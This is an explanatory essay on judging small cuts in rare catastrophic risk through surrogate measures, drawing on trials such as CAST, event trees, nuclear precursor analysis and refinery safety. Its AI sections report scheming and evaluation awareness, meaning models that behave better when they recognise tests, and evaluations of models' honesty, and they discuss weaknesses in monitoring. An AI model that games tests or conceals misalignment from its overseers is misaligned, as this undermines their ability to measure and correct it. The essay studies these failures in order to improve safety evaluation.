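Suppose an experiment tests smaller school classes, and long-run data show that each extra point in maths goes with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of finishing school, and each extra point in reading with a 0.3 percentage point higher chance. If smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, the predicted effect on finishing school is 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.6 percentage points.

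The method rests on three assumptions. Treatment in the experiment must be random, or as good as random after adjusting for background characteristics. The early measures must capture the whole effect of treatment on the outcome, as Prentice required. And people with the same early measures and background must have the same average outcome in both sets of data, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. They prove that if nobody records both the treatment and the outcome for the same people, no pattern in the data can contradict these assumptions taken together.

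Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme with known long-run results. In Riverside, the programme had raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. They set those results aside and tried to recover them from early data, using an index built from three other parts of the state. With the first year and a half of data, the estimate from the index was 6.1 points. The average effect over that year and a half was 11.7 points, so assuming it would last would have greatly overstated the nine-year average.

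With only the first three months of data, the index estimated an effect of only 1.1 points. Only the nine-year results showed that a year and a half was long enough. A direct test also rejected comparability at that point, though the discrepancy was only about one percentage point. Without the assumption that the early measures capture the whole effect, the data are compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indices that researchers have checked against long-run outcomes.

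Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) ran a broader test in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, using nine randomised trials in developing countries lasting 5 to 20 years. The surrogate index underestimated positive long-term effects by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, probably in part because the early measures missed some of the ways the programmes helped. Its standard errors were about half as large as those from the actual long-term outcomes.

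That trade is a poor one for very small effects, though it may suit someone studying a cash grant. On the same scale, a fall in annual risk from 0.3% to 0.27% is about 0.005 standard deviations, roughly a ninth of the average bias. The bias might shrink along with the effect, since missing pathways probably account for a proportion of the benefit rather than a fixed amount, but nobody could confirm this for a catastrophe without observing the long-run outcome.

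Online platforms are in a much better position, because they run thousands of experiments a year and can let some of them run longer. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But the experts at the workshop agreed that validating a surrogate index requires at least some long-run experiments. Most also thought that an index works only for the class of experiment it came from, so one built on changes to notifications could be badly wrong about changes to content ranking. They warned that an index's confidence intervals are often too narrow because they don't account for the chance that its assumptions are wrong.

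### Working with a doubtful surrogate

Recent work tries to measure how much the conclusions depend on these assumptions. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) examines the risk that a treatment improves the surrogate but makes the outcome worse. It considers a new trial that measures only the surrogate, after an earlier trial that measured both. The relationship between surrogate and outcome may have changed since the earlier trial, so the method generates many relationships that differ somewhat from the original and calculates the effect on the outcome that each implies. If the treatment does harm in many of these cases, the favourable result on the surrogate is not safe to rely on.

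With a single earlier trial, the answer depends on how much the analyst allows the relationship between the intermediate measure and the outcome to vary. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) extends the method to several completed trials, which provide some evidence of how much the relationship varies in practice. It applies the extended method to trials of schizophrenia treatments.

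*Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (Liu, Levis and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where researchers observe the outcome for at least some participants. The procedure makes one estimate that doesn't assume the surrogate is valid and others that do, then chooses the one with the lowest estimated error, counting both bias and noise. This gives a more precise answer when the surrogate is good, and including the first estimate limits the error when it is bad. That protection requires some observed outcomes, because the first estimate can't be made without them.

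A close medical parallel to a rare catastrophe is a vaccine against group B streptococcus, a bacterium that can kill young infants. The disease affects about 1 to 3 in every 1,000 babies. The upper figure, 0.3%, is the same as the annual risk in the running example. A trial that counted cases would have to be so large that nobody has run one. Developers plan instead to measure antibodies in umbilical cord blood. In babies whose mothers were not vaccinated, these antibodies are strongly associated with protection. Gilbert, Peng and colleagues (2025) set out a way to analyse such a trial in *A surrogate endpoint-based provisional approval causal roadmap, illustrated by vaccine development*. As far as they know, every earlier vaccine approval based on antibody measurements followed trials that counted cases of the disease.

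Gilbert and colleagues use data from unvaccinated people to estimate the link between antibodies and disease, then adjust it with two numbers the analyst must supply. The first accounts for differences between the people in that study and the people in the trial. The second is the extra risk that vaccinated babies might have compared with unvaccinated babies who have the same antibodies. A regulator can choose pessimistic values for both and check whether the vaccine would still look worthwhile.

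If the predicted effect is large, an intervention can still be beneficial even when the intermediate measure misses some added risk. Suppose the antibody data predict a risk of 0.3% without a vaccine and 0.06% with it, an 80% reduction. If vaccinated babies had an extra risk of 0.06 percentage points that was not reflected in their antibody levels, the vaccine would still cut the risk by 60%. The extra risk would have to reach 0.24 points to cancel the benefit. In the running example, where the predicted fall is from 0.3% to 0.27%, an extra 0.03 points would cancel it.

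### Catastrophes that have never happened

Even for the vaccine, researchers can learn from babies who fell ill. Every method described here either estimates the link between the surrogate and the outcome from cases where the outcome was observed, or leaves the analyst to assume it. There are no observed cases of human extinction or of an AI system taking permanent control of the world.

Collecting more data on the surrogate doesn't solve this. Suppose researchers recorded a million safety-test results and no catastrophe followed any of them. A surrogate index fitted to these data would predict zero risk for any test result, so the estimated effect of every intervention, whether excellent or disastrous, would be zero. The trial-level correlation would be undefined, because the effects on the outcome would not vary.

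Waiting for a few catastrophes would not be enough either. Ten trials, each able to detect a one-tenth cut in a 0.3% annual risk, would need about 10 million world-years in total. Buyse and colleagues had twice as many trials, and even so, a single trial could move the threshold in their data from 0.86 to 0.77.

Researchers can still validate the surrogate against an intermediate outcome that does occur, and assume how often that outcome leads to catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that laboratory accidents cause 100 small outbreaks a year, and that each has a 0.003% chance of growing into a catastrophic epidemic. The annual risk of catastrophe is then about 0.3%. If a new safety rule prevents ten of the outbreaks and the other 90 are no more dangerous than before, the risk falls to 0.27%. Detecting the fall from 100 outbreaks a year to 90 takes about 15 years of data with the rule and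 15 without it. Researchers could also use outbreaks to validate an earlier measure, such as how well laboratory staff perform in inspections, by checking whether changes that improve inspection results also reduce outbreaks.

The chance that a small outbreak becomes a catastrophe would still be an assumption. If the rule mainly stops careless accidents that would have died out anyway, the ten prevented outbreaks may be only half as dangerous as the average. The risk would then fall by half as much as expected, to 0.285%. If the rule also made laboratories slower to report the accidents that still happen, the remaining outbreaks might become more dangerous. An 11% increase in the danger of each would cancel the whole benefit, even though the number of outbreaks had fallen by a tenth.

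Evidence about mechanisms can make the last link more or less plausible. Gilbert and colleagues give particular weight to experiments that change the surrogate directly, for example in animals, because these can show whether the surrogate helps to prevent the disease or is only correlated with protection. For the outbreaks, researchers could study how quickly past ones spread, how soon health authorities noticed them and what stopped them. Such evidence might rule out a tenfold error in the last link, but is unlikely to rule out an 11% error.

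## How a measure can improve while the risk does not

An assumed link between a measure and an outcome can be wrong in direction as well as in size. A well-known case comes from cardiology, where two drugs improved the measure doctors were targeting but more than doubled the death rate.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with many extra, out-of-rhythm heartbeats were unusually likely to die suddenly. Several drugs could suppress these beats. Mike Lauer, a cardiologist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), recalls in NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018) that doctors therefore expected the drugs to prevent sudden deaths. Many were so sure of this that they thought it would be unethical to run a trial in which some patients got a placebo.

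A pilot study gave about 400 patients one of four drugs and another 100 a placebo. *Relation of baseline characteristics to suppression of ventricular arrhythmias* counted a treatment as successful if it cut extra heartbeats by at least 70% and runs of them by at least 90%. The pilot was not designed to test whether the drugs saved lives. The FDA approved two of them, encainide and flecainide, for life-threatening rhythm disturbances and for some milder ones with symptoms, but doctors also gave them to people whose extra beats caused no trouble. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a cardiologist's editorial, cites the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other by 1989.

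The full trial, known as CAST, enrolled heart-attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Everyone first tried the drugs, and only people for whom a drug suppressed the extra beats entered the main phase. According to the investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989), 1,727 of the 2,309 people recruited by March 1989 responded, and the investigators randomly assigned them to the active drug or a placebo. This design ensured that every patient who received a drug in the main phase had already responded to it on the surrogate measure, the number of extra beats.

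In April 1989, the investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide after the trial's safety board reviewed the interim deaths. Journal Watch (1991) reports the final totals after an average of 10 months: 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
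| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The drugs were meant to prevent deaths from arrhythmia, but these were the deaths they caused most. Fainting, angina, heart failure, further heart attacks and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about equally common in both groups, so these intermediate measures did not reveal the danger either. An investigator who tracked only these measures and the extra beats would have concluded that the drugs worked and had no serious side effects.

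Watching patients in the clinic would have been just as misleading. Among almost 3,000 people in CAST and its successor, those whose extra beats were easy to suppress had 41% fewer deaths and cardiac arrests from arrhythmia than those whose beats were hard to suppress, and 34% fewer after the investigators adjusted for other differences between the patients. A doctor would have correctly noticed that patients who responded to the drug lived longer, but those patients were healthier to begin with, and the drug was still killing some of them.

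The investigators kept testing a third drug, moricizine, which had shown no significant harm by 1989. They stopped that part early too, because of excess deaths in patients' first 14 days on the drug. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) reports that in the long-term phase, 49 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest from arrhythmia, compared with 42 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

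CAST detected the harm from the other two drugs because the harm was large. About 370 patients in each group are enough to detect a rise in the death rate from 3.5% to 8.3%. If the drugs had raised it by only a tenth, to 3.85%, the trial would have needed about 45,000 in each group. Doctors would probably have kept prescribing them, citing the good surrogate result and an inconclusive trial.

### Three routes to the paradox

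A surrogate paradox occurs when an intervention improves the surrogate, a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, and the intervention still makes the outcome worse. In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele described three ways this can happen, and *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) summarises them.

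An intervention can improve a measure without reducing the risk if it also causes harm that the measure doesn't capture. For example, a heart drug may suppress harmless extra beats but also make a lethal rhythm more likely. The editorial on the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) raised this possibility, though the final analysis did not explain the mechanism.

A surrogate can also mislead because of confounding, where a hidden cause affects both the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose well-funded laboratories hold more safety drills, but have fewer accidents only because they can also buy better equipment. If the drills themselves tire the staff and cause a few accidents, a rule requiring more drills will make laboratories more dangerous, even though laboratories with more drills are safer on average.

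In VanderWeele's remaining route, the least intuitive, an intervention may improve the surrogate in cases where it doesn't matter and worsen it in the few where it does. Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI systems, of which 900 do office work and 100 control power stations. It measures how many ask a person before doing something irreversible. Office systems never cause a serious accident, whether they ask or not. A power station system has a 2% chance of causing one in a year if it asks and 10% if it doesn't. At first, half the systems of each kind ask, so the company should expect 50 × 2% + 50 × 10% = 6 serious accidents a year.

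New training then raises the share of office systems that ask from 50% to 80%. In power stations it lowers the share from 50% to 40%, perhaps because the training also rewarded quick action in emergencies. Across all 1,000 systems, the share that ask rises from 50% to 76%, but the expected number of accidents also rises, to 40 × 2% + 60 × 10% = 6.8. Confounding doesn't explain this, because asking does prevent accidents and the training has no other effect on them. The overall share is misleading because it averages over systems for which asking matters and systems for which it doesn't.

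VanderWeele suggested turning the three routes into questions to ask about any surrogate. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* notes that the answers are subjective and that a "yes" doesn't prove the surrogate is bad. Three answers of "probably not" would justify more confidence, though cardiologists in 1985 might well have given those answers about extra heartbeats.

### How often surrogates hold up

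CAST is famous partly because its result was extreme, so it can't show how often surrogates fail. Researchers searched the 1990 to 2011 issues of three leading medical journals and found 220 trials of heart treatments that used a surrogate as the main endpoint. The treatment improved the surrogate in 157 of them (71%). Only 59 of the 220 had a later trial that measured outcomes such as deaths and heart attacks.

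In 24 of those 59 cases, the later trial confirmed a good result on the surrogate. In 20, the surrogate had improved but the later trial found no benefit. A good surrogate result therefore held up in 24 of 44 cases, or 55%. A treatment that had failed on the surrogate was later found to help patients in only three cases. The researchers concluded that surrogates may be better for ruling treatments out than for showing that they work.

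The 55% is only a rough guide, because investigators choose which treatments to test again, and the 161 they did not retest might have done better or worse. A later trial that found no significant benefit may have been too small to detect one, and most such failures are not reversals like CAST. Even so, these were heart treatments, and researchers understand heart biology fairly well and can count thousands of deaths.

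Surrogates can also mislead about the size of a benefit. *Surrogate endpoints in trials*, a call for better reporting, cites a finding that trials with a surrogate as the main outcome overstate benefits by more than 40%. Some of that excess may be unrelated to the link between surrogate and outcome. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials* (Wallach, Ciani and colleagues, 2018) compared the trials that won FDA approval for new drugs with later trials of the same drugs on the same surrogates. For surrogates with a yes-or-no result, the effect, measured in odds, was 50% larger in the approval trials, though this estimate is uncertain, with only 12 pairs of trials and a confidence interval from 1% to 123%. For surrogates on a continuous scale, there was no difference on average.

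A drug that improves an intermediate measure may not reduce the risk, even if another drug that improves the same measure does. Rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, lowered blood sugar and won approval in the United States in 1999. A later trial followed 4,447 patients for six years and found no reduction in cardiovascular risk and more hospital admissions for heart failure. Jardiance, another diabetes drug, also won approval because it lowered blood sugar, and within two years a trial showed that it reduced deaths from heart disease, as Hsiao and colleagues recount. The drugs' effects on blood sugar alone gave no reason to expect such different results.

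### Calculating the chance of a reversal

With enough past trials, statisticians can estimate how likely a reversal is. Elliott and colleagues proposed a method in 2015 that treats the effects on the surrogate and on the outcome as varying together from trial to trial along a two-dimensional bell curve. If we know the new intervention's effect on the surrogate exactly, the chance that it makes the outcome worse is

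P(reversal) = Φ(−m / (τ × √(1−ρ²)))

Here m is the benefit the surrogate predicts, τ is the standard deviation of the interventions' effects on the outcome, and ρ is the correlation between effects on the surrogate and effects on the outcome. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The denominator is the typical error of a prediction from the surrogate.

The intervention in the running example has a predicted benefit of 0.106 in log-odds. Suppose the effects of similar interventions have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the correlation is 0.9, which would be excellent for a surrogate. The typical error is then 0.3 × √0.19, or 0.131, and the chance that the intervention raises the risk is 21%. An intervention predicted to halve the risk would have less than a one-in-ten-million chance of raising it.

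The chance of a reversal also depends heavily on the correlation. In the running example, it would be 0.6% with the correlation of 0.99 from the advanced colorectal cancer trials, and 30% with the 0.74 that results from leaving out the outlying trial. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues likewise note that some danger remains even with a very strong correlation if the effects are small. They extend the method to calculate the chance separately for different groups of patients, an approach that could have exposed the problem with the power stations.

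A bell curve may be a poor description of how trials differ. The resilience methods of Hsiao and colleagues and of Hsiao and Parast relax this assumption by varying the whole curve that relates the surrogate to the outcome. Both define the "resilience probability" as the share of simulated cases in which the treatment does harm, so a higher value is worse, despite the name. Hsiao and colleagues also define a "resilience bound", a pessimistic estimate of the effect on the outcome, and a "resilience set", which contains the curves for which that bound stays above a chosen level.

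*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) derives conditions that rule out a reversal and that researchers can check with observed data alone. Hsiao and Parast object that such checks are unnecessary in a completed trial that recorded the outcome, because researchers can already see whether the treatment did harm. The danger is in the next trial, which records only the surrogate.

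For a catastrophe that has never happened, an analyst has to assume values for τ and ρ, but can vary them to see which would reverse the conclusion. If the predicted cut is only a tenth, many ordinary values leave a sizeable chance of harm.

### Tests that a model recognises

In AI safety, when a measure improves but the risk does not, the reason is often that the model behaves better in tests but not in real use. A developer wants a model to behave well when it controls something important, but usually has to measure its behaviour in an artificial scenario. If the model can tell the two apart, training may improve its behaviour only in the artificial one. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested evaluation awareness.

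In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published a study on reducing scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. They trained models to reason about a set of rules against covert actions before doing a task. Covert actions then became far less common, even in kinds of tests not included in the training. But the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made the models more aware of being tested, and more common when they made them less aware. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use, and the researchers could not determine how much.

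Later work found that leading models can often tell tests from real use, and that some behave worse when researchers suppress the internal activity linked to this recognition. The suppression experiments show that awareness of being tested affects behaviour, but a model altered this way may not behave as the original would in real use.

If a model gets slightly better at recognising tests, it can look safer. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1% of high-stakes situations, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, its measured rate of dangerous behaviour is 0.1%. If new training raises its recognition rate to 91% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 0.09%. This is a 10% relative reduction, as in the running example, but the model is as dangerous as before. Running more tests would measure the drop more precisely but would not show that the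 risk is unchanged.

Counting only the tests that the model shows no sign of recognising can still give a misleading comparison. The model may recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning, and the training may also change which tests it recognises. If the training teaches the model to spot the most artificial scenarios, the tests that remain unrecognised will be more realistic than the unrecognised tests before training. The comparison is then unfair for the same reason that it is unfair to compare treated and untreated HIV patients with the same viral load.

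Developers can avoid part of the problem by monitoring real use, where the model's behaviour matters directly. This works for common, minor misbehaviour, but situations in which a model could cause a catastrophe are rare, and it would be dangerous to let many occur just to collect data.

### When a safeguard changes what people do

An intervention can also work as intended on an AI model and still raise the risk through its effect on people. A developer with a new safeguard may release its models sooner, give them more freedom, or check them less carefully. Such harm bypasses the surrogate, as in VanderWeele's account.

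Suppose a developer holds back each year's new model for two months of safety work, and people then use it for ten months at a risk of 0.03% a month, or 0.3% a year. A new safeguard cuts the monthly risk by a tenth, to 0.027%, and the developer is reassured enough to release the model at once. Every test of the model would correctly show that it had become safer, but the annual risk would rise by 8%, to 0.324%, because people would use the model for twelve months instead of ten.

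Complacency can have the same effect without any change in the schedule. Suppose a model attempts ten dangerous actions a year and human reviewers catch half of them, so five get through. If a safeguard reduces the attempts to nine but the reviewers, seeing fewer problems, relax and catch only 40%, then 5.4 get through.

These numbers are invented, and people might react in the opposite way. For example, a developer could decide to delay a release after a safety test uncovers an alarming behaviour. A funder can make such a reversal less likely by paying for a safeguard only if the developer keeps its release date and its reviewers. But the funder has to measure what the developer and the reviewers do, because tests of the model won't show it.

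### Capability behind both the score and the risk

General capability is the most obvious confounder for measures of AI safety. A more capable model understands instructions better, makes fewer mistakes and knows more facts, so it scores higher on many tests, whatever they are meant to measure. The same abilities would make it more dangerous if it pursued a harmful goal or helped someone who did.

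*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared many language models' scores on safety benchmarks with a single measure of general capability, derived from the models' results on ordinary benchmarks. More capable models scored higher on many of the safety benchmarks, so a developer could improve these scores just by training a larger model. The paper uses the word "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress in safety. On some other benchmarks the correlation was weak, or more capable models did worse, so the criticism does not apply to every safety test.

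The models in that comparison are now old, but the argument doesn't depend on them. In 2025 Ren and other researchers published MASK, a benchmark designed to measure honesty separately from knowledge. It first establishes what a model believes, then pressures the model to state something else. A model that sincerely states a false belief is wrong but honest. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, which a test that scored only whether answers were true would have hidden.

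A test of something irrelevant would also correlate weakly with capability, so a low correlation does not make a test a good surrogate. A high correlation is not always a bad sign, because greater capability reduces some risks, such as a model deleting files because it misunderstood a request. A score that rises with capability is misleading only when people use it to judge a risk that capability increases.

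A developer can measure a safeguard's effect by comparing the same model with and without it. This holds capability roughly constant and is the nearest thing in AI safety to a randomised trial. Comparing this year's model with last year's mixes the safeguard's effect with the effects of everything else that has changed.

### Why the risk was low in July 2026

A low risk is also weak evidence that safeguards work if it has another explanation. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developer did not intend. Some of the argument's eight parts concern what the models can do, such as the claim that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others concern what the models are inclined to do. For example, Anthropic considered it very unlikely that they had a severe,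 pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed, based on experience with earlier models, how it had trained the new ones, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, and tests of the models' behaviour. Still others concern safeguards, such as monitoring, that would probably prevent harm from several kinds of misalignment.

METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public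 version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had acknowledged some of the same weaknesses among the four limitations it lists for its case: the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, their abilities and inclinations may change suddenly as they grow, they may recognise tests more often than it believes, and some may be misaligned in ways that appear only in certain situations and are harder to find than it expects. Either of the last two could let a model do well on the tests and badly elsewhere.

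Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. Its feedback led METR to make small changes to wording and method, but not to its conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their view of what kept the risk low is therefore an expert judgement about Anthropic's evidence, not a measurement.

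If models so far have not been capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the absence of one is little evidence that their alignment training worked. A harmful model too incapable to do such damage would have the same record as a harmless one. The difference would show only in more capable models, and by then good results from the earlier models might have persuaded people to trust the later ones.

METR had much fuller access for its second review, which covered the part of the report on AI systems that automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this kind of risk. The limits on capability that reassured METR in October may therefore not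 last long. A safeguard that contributed little to the low risk in July would then have to contribute much more.

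## Breaking a rare disaster into steps that can be counted

A catastrophe that has never happened may depend on events that happen often, or that researchers can stage. Engineers study such events with an event tree, which starts with something going wrong, such as a power cut at a nuclear reactor, and branches at each safeguard, which either works or fails. Each path ends in safety or disaster, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

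Suppose, for illustration, that the 0.3% risk in the running example comes entirely from terrorists who order the DNA of a dangerous virus from a commercial supplier. In a given year there is a 10% chance that someone tries. If someone does, there is a 20% chance that the supplier's screening misses the order. If the order gets through, there is a 15% chance that the buyer makes the virus and starts a catastrophic epidemic. The annual risk is

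0.1 × 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.003

The last two probabilities are conditional. The 15% applies only to people whose orders got through, and they may be more skilled than those whose orders did not.

Screening software that missed 18% of dangerous orders instead of 20% would lower the annual risk to 0.27%. Researchers could check the software by sending suppliers test orders. Detecting the improvement with 80% power would take about 6,000 orders with each version, whereas counting catastrophes would take nearly 500,000 world-years per group. But the 6,000 orders have to be independent. If they are small variations on 50 genetic sequences and the software treats all variants of a sequence alike, they provide little more information than 50 orders.

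### Why the unknown steps cancel

Test orders don't reveal how often terrorists will try to buy DNA, or how often they would succeed in using it. Neither number is needed to find the relative reduction. If a is the chance of an attempt and c is the chance of an epidemic once an order gets through, the new risk divided by the old one is

(a × 0.18 × c) / (a × 0.2 × c) = 0.18 / 0.2 = 0.9

The software would cut the annual risk by a tenth whatever a and c are. This holds even if each could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, which would put the annual risk anywhere from 0.002% to 5%.

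The absolute reduction could be anywhere from 0.0002 to 0.5 percentage points. A funder has to account for this uncertainty when comparing screening with a telescope that looks for asteroids, but not when comparing two screening programs, because it affects both programs equally.

### Where the cancelling fails

The calculation assumes that every catastrophe follows the same path. If half of the 0.3% risk comes from other paths, such as laboratory accidents, the software lowers the total by only a twentieth, to 0.285%. Sienicki and Sienicki give a similar warning about extinction by AI. Blocking an essential step lowers the risk from one path, but they argue that any claim about the overall risk requires examining other paths and shared weaknesses.

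Shared weaknesses can make several steps fail together. Suppose governments are vigilant in half of all years. In those years, screening misses 5% of dangerous orders, and 5% of the missed orders lead to an epidemic. In the other half, governments are lax and the figures are 35% and 25%. The averages are still 20% and 15%, so an analyst who measured each step separately would calculate a risk of 0.3%. The true risk is 0.45%, because both safeguards tend to fail in the same years.

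The relative reduction in risk then depends on when the new software helps. Lowering the miss rate from 35% to 31% only in lax years reduces the average from 20% to 18% and the risk by 11%. Lowering it from 5% to 1% only in vigilant years reduces the average by the same amount, but the risk by only 2%. A trial that reported only the average miss rate could not distinguish these cases.

Unlike a faulty valve, an attacker can respond to a safeguard. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that cyber attackers constantly adapt to new defences, so models based on past attacks quickly go out of date. Attackers can also undo much of a small improvement just by trying repeatedly. If a terrorist can order from ten suppliers that screen independently, the new software reduces the chance that at least one misses the order from 89.3% to 86.3%. That is a relative cut of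 3.4%, whereas a trial of single orders would correctly show a cut of 10%. A terrorist might also give up on suppliers and steal the virus from a laboratory.

### Near misses at nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used event trees since 1979 to learn from near-accidents. Analysts in its accident sequence precursor programme look for events that could have led to core damage, the overheating and partial destruction of a reactor's fuel, if other things had also gone wrong. To score an event, they enter the failures that actually occurred into a model of the reactor and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too (NRC, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description*, 2024).

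Suppose a storm cuts off a reactor's outside power while one of its two backup generators is out for repair. If the other generator has a 5% chance of failing and the operators have a 10% chance of not restoring power in time, the event scores 0.5%. When inspectors find broken equipment before it is needed, the score is how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event counts as a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, with a stricter threshold for some reactor shutdowns, and as a significant precursor if it scores at least one in 1,000.

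A 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama has the highest score on the NRC's list of significant precursors, at 40%. An engineer checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to cables, and the fire disabled all the emergency cooling systems of one reactor. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in Ohio, which scored only 0.1%. Eighteen months later, a loss of cooling water and a stuck relief valve led to severe core damage at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

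One accident cannot show that the Davis-Besse score was too low. But Minogue (1983), who directed the NRC's research office, acknowledged in *Interim Research Information Letter 136* that the models of the time dealt poorly with harmful actions by operators. Such actions had contributed to the Three Mile Island accident.

Dividing the sum of the scores by the total years of reactor operation gives an estimate of how often core damage should occur. The programme's first report, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982), identified 169 precursors among about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979. It estimated 1.7 to 4.5 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. The Three Mile Island accident accounted for about half of this estimate.

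The nuclear industry's safety institute replied that the estimate was 30 times too high because the report ignored improvements made since the accidents and gave operators too little credit for improvising. The report's preface said that, with only one real accident for comparison, the estimate might be two or three times too low or 10 to 100 times too high. Minogue called the frequency of core damage the programme's least reliable result, because estimates for later steps in an event tree depend more on extrapolation and less on observation. He had more confidence in the list of events that had come closest to disaster.

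In the longer worldwide record, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, counted five core-damage accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, or 0.33 per 1,000 reactor-years, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1. International guidelines allow older plants at most 0.1 per 1,000, which would mean an average of 1.5 accidents over that time. At that rate, the chance of five or more would be 2% if accidents were independent. But three of the five were at Fukushima, where one tsunami struck all three reactors. If Fukushima counts as one accident, the total is three, and the chance of three or more is 19%.

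Near misses can show large changes in risk. Wheatley and colleagues used American precursors to estimate that the frequency of core damage fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. They attribute the fall to new equipment and lessons from the accident. They consider risk models more useful for comparing designs than for stating the absolute risk. One reason is that about 30% of American precursors from 2000 to 2010 followed sequences that the NRC's models did not contain. If 30% of the risk also lay outside the models, a safeguard that cut the modelled risk by 10% would cut the total by 7%.

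A one-tenth change is still hard to detect. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors in American reactors from 2015 to 2024, or 7.4 a year. Detecting a one-tenth fall in their frequency would take about 200 years of data before the change and 200 after it. This is far less than half a million years, but the frequency of precursors is a poor measure of the risk, because two of the 74 events account for about 65% of the total score. The total for the decade therefore has a standard error of at least 46%.

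### Minor injuries and major accidents

Factory injuries are much more common than reactor near misses, and safety managers have long used these injuries to judge the risk of worse accidents. In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich analysed about 50,000 workplace incidents and proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 incidents without injury. Managers drew these numbers as a triangle, with the major injury at the top. Many concluded that minor and major accidents have the same causes, so that reducing the minor ones would reduce the major ones in proportion.

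*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) provides some evidence for part of this idea. It covers more than 25,000 American mines from 2000 to 2012. Mines with more minor incidents in one year were more likely to have a death the next year, and severe injuries predicted deaths better than mild ones. The triangle's exact form depended on how Yorio and Moore classified severity.

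Minor incidents can therefore help inspectors find dangerous mines. But a campaign to reduce minor incidents may not save lives, just as suppressing extra heartbeats did not save heart patients. In the late 1980s, safety staff at General Motors noticed that the hazards that killed workers were unrelated to the ones that caused sprains and strains. Their former director recalls in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* that senior managers' belief in the triangle was "a huge barrier" to convincing them of this.

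The same belief contributed to complacency at BP's refinery in Texas City. An explosion there on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180 (US Chemical Safety Board, *Refinery Explosion and Fire*, 2007). BP had greatly reduced personal injuries at its refineries. According to CBS News, an independent panel concluded that the company had "mistakenly interpreted" this reduction as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of fires, explosions and toxic leaks.

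There were warning signs of a disaster. ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007) reports that the refinery had had 23 deaths in the previous 30 years and many releases of hazardous material. But investigators found that most attention went to the injury rate. The Chemical Safety Board also criticised the government's workplace safety agency for concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates. CBS News reported that this had drawn attention away from rarer catastrophes.

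An event tree shows why the injury rate can be a poor measure of explosion risk. Suppose a refinery has 100 injuries a year, 95 from slips and falls and five from leaks of flammable gas. Better handrails that prevent ten of the falls cut the injury rate by 10% but leave the risk of an explosion unchanged. Preventing one leak cuts the injury rate by only 1%, but may do much more to prevent an explosion. Managers can learn more about explosion risk by counting leaks than by counting injuries, because leaks, unlike most falls, are a step towards an explosion.

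### Models of AI misuse

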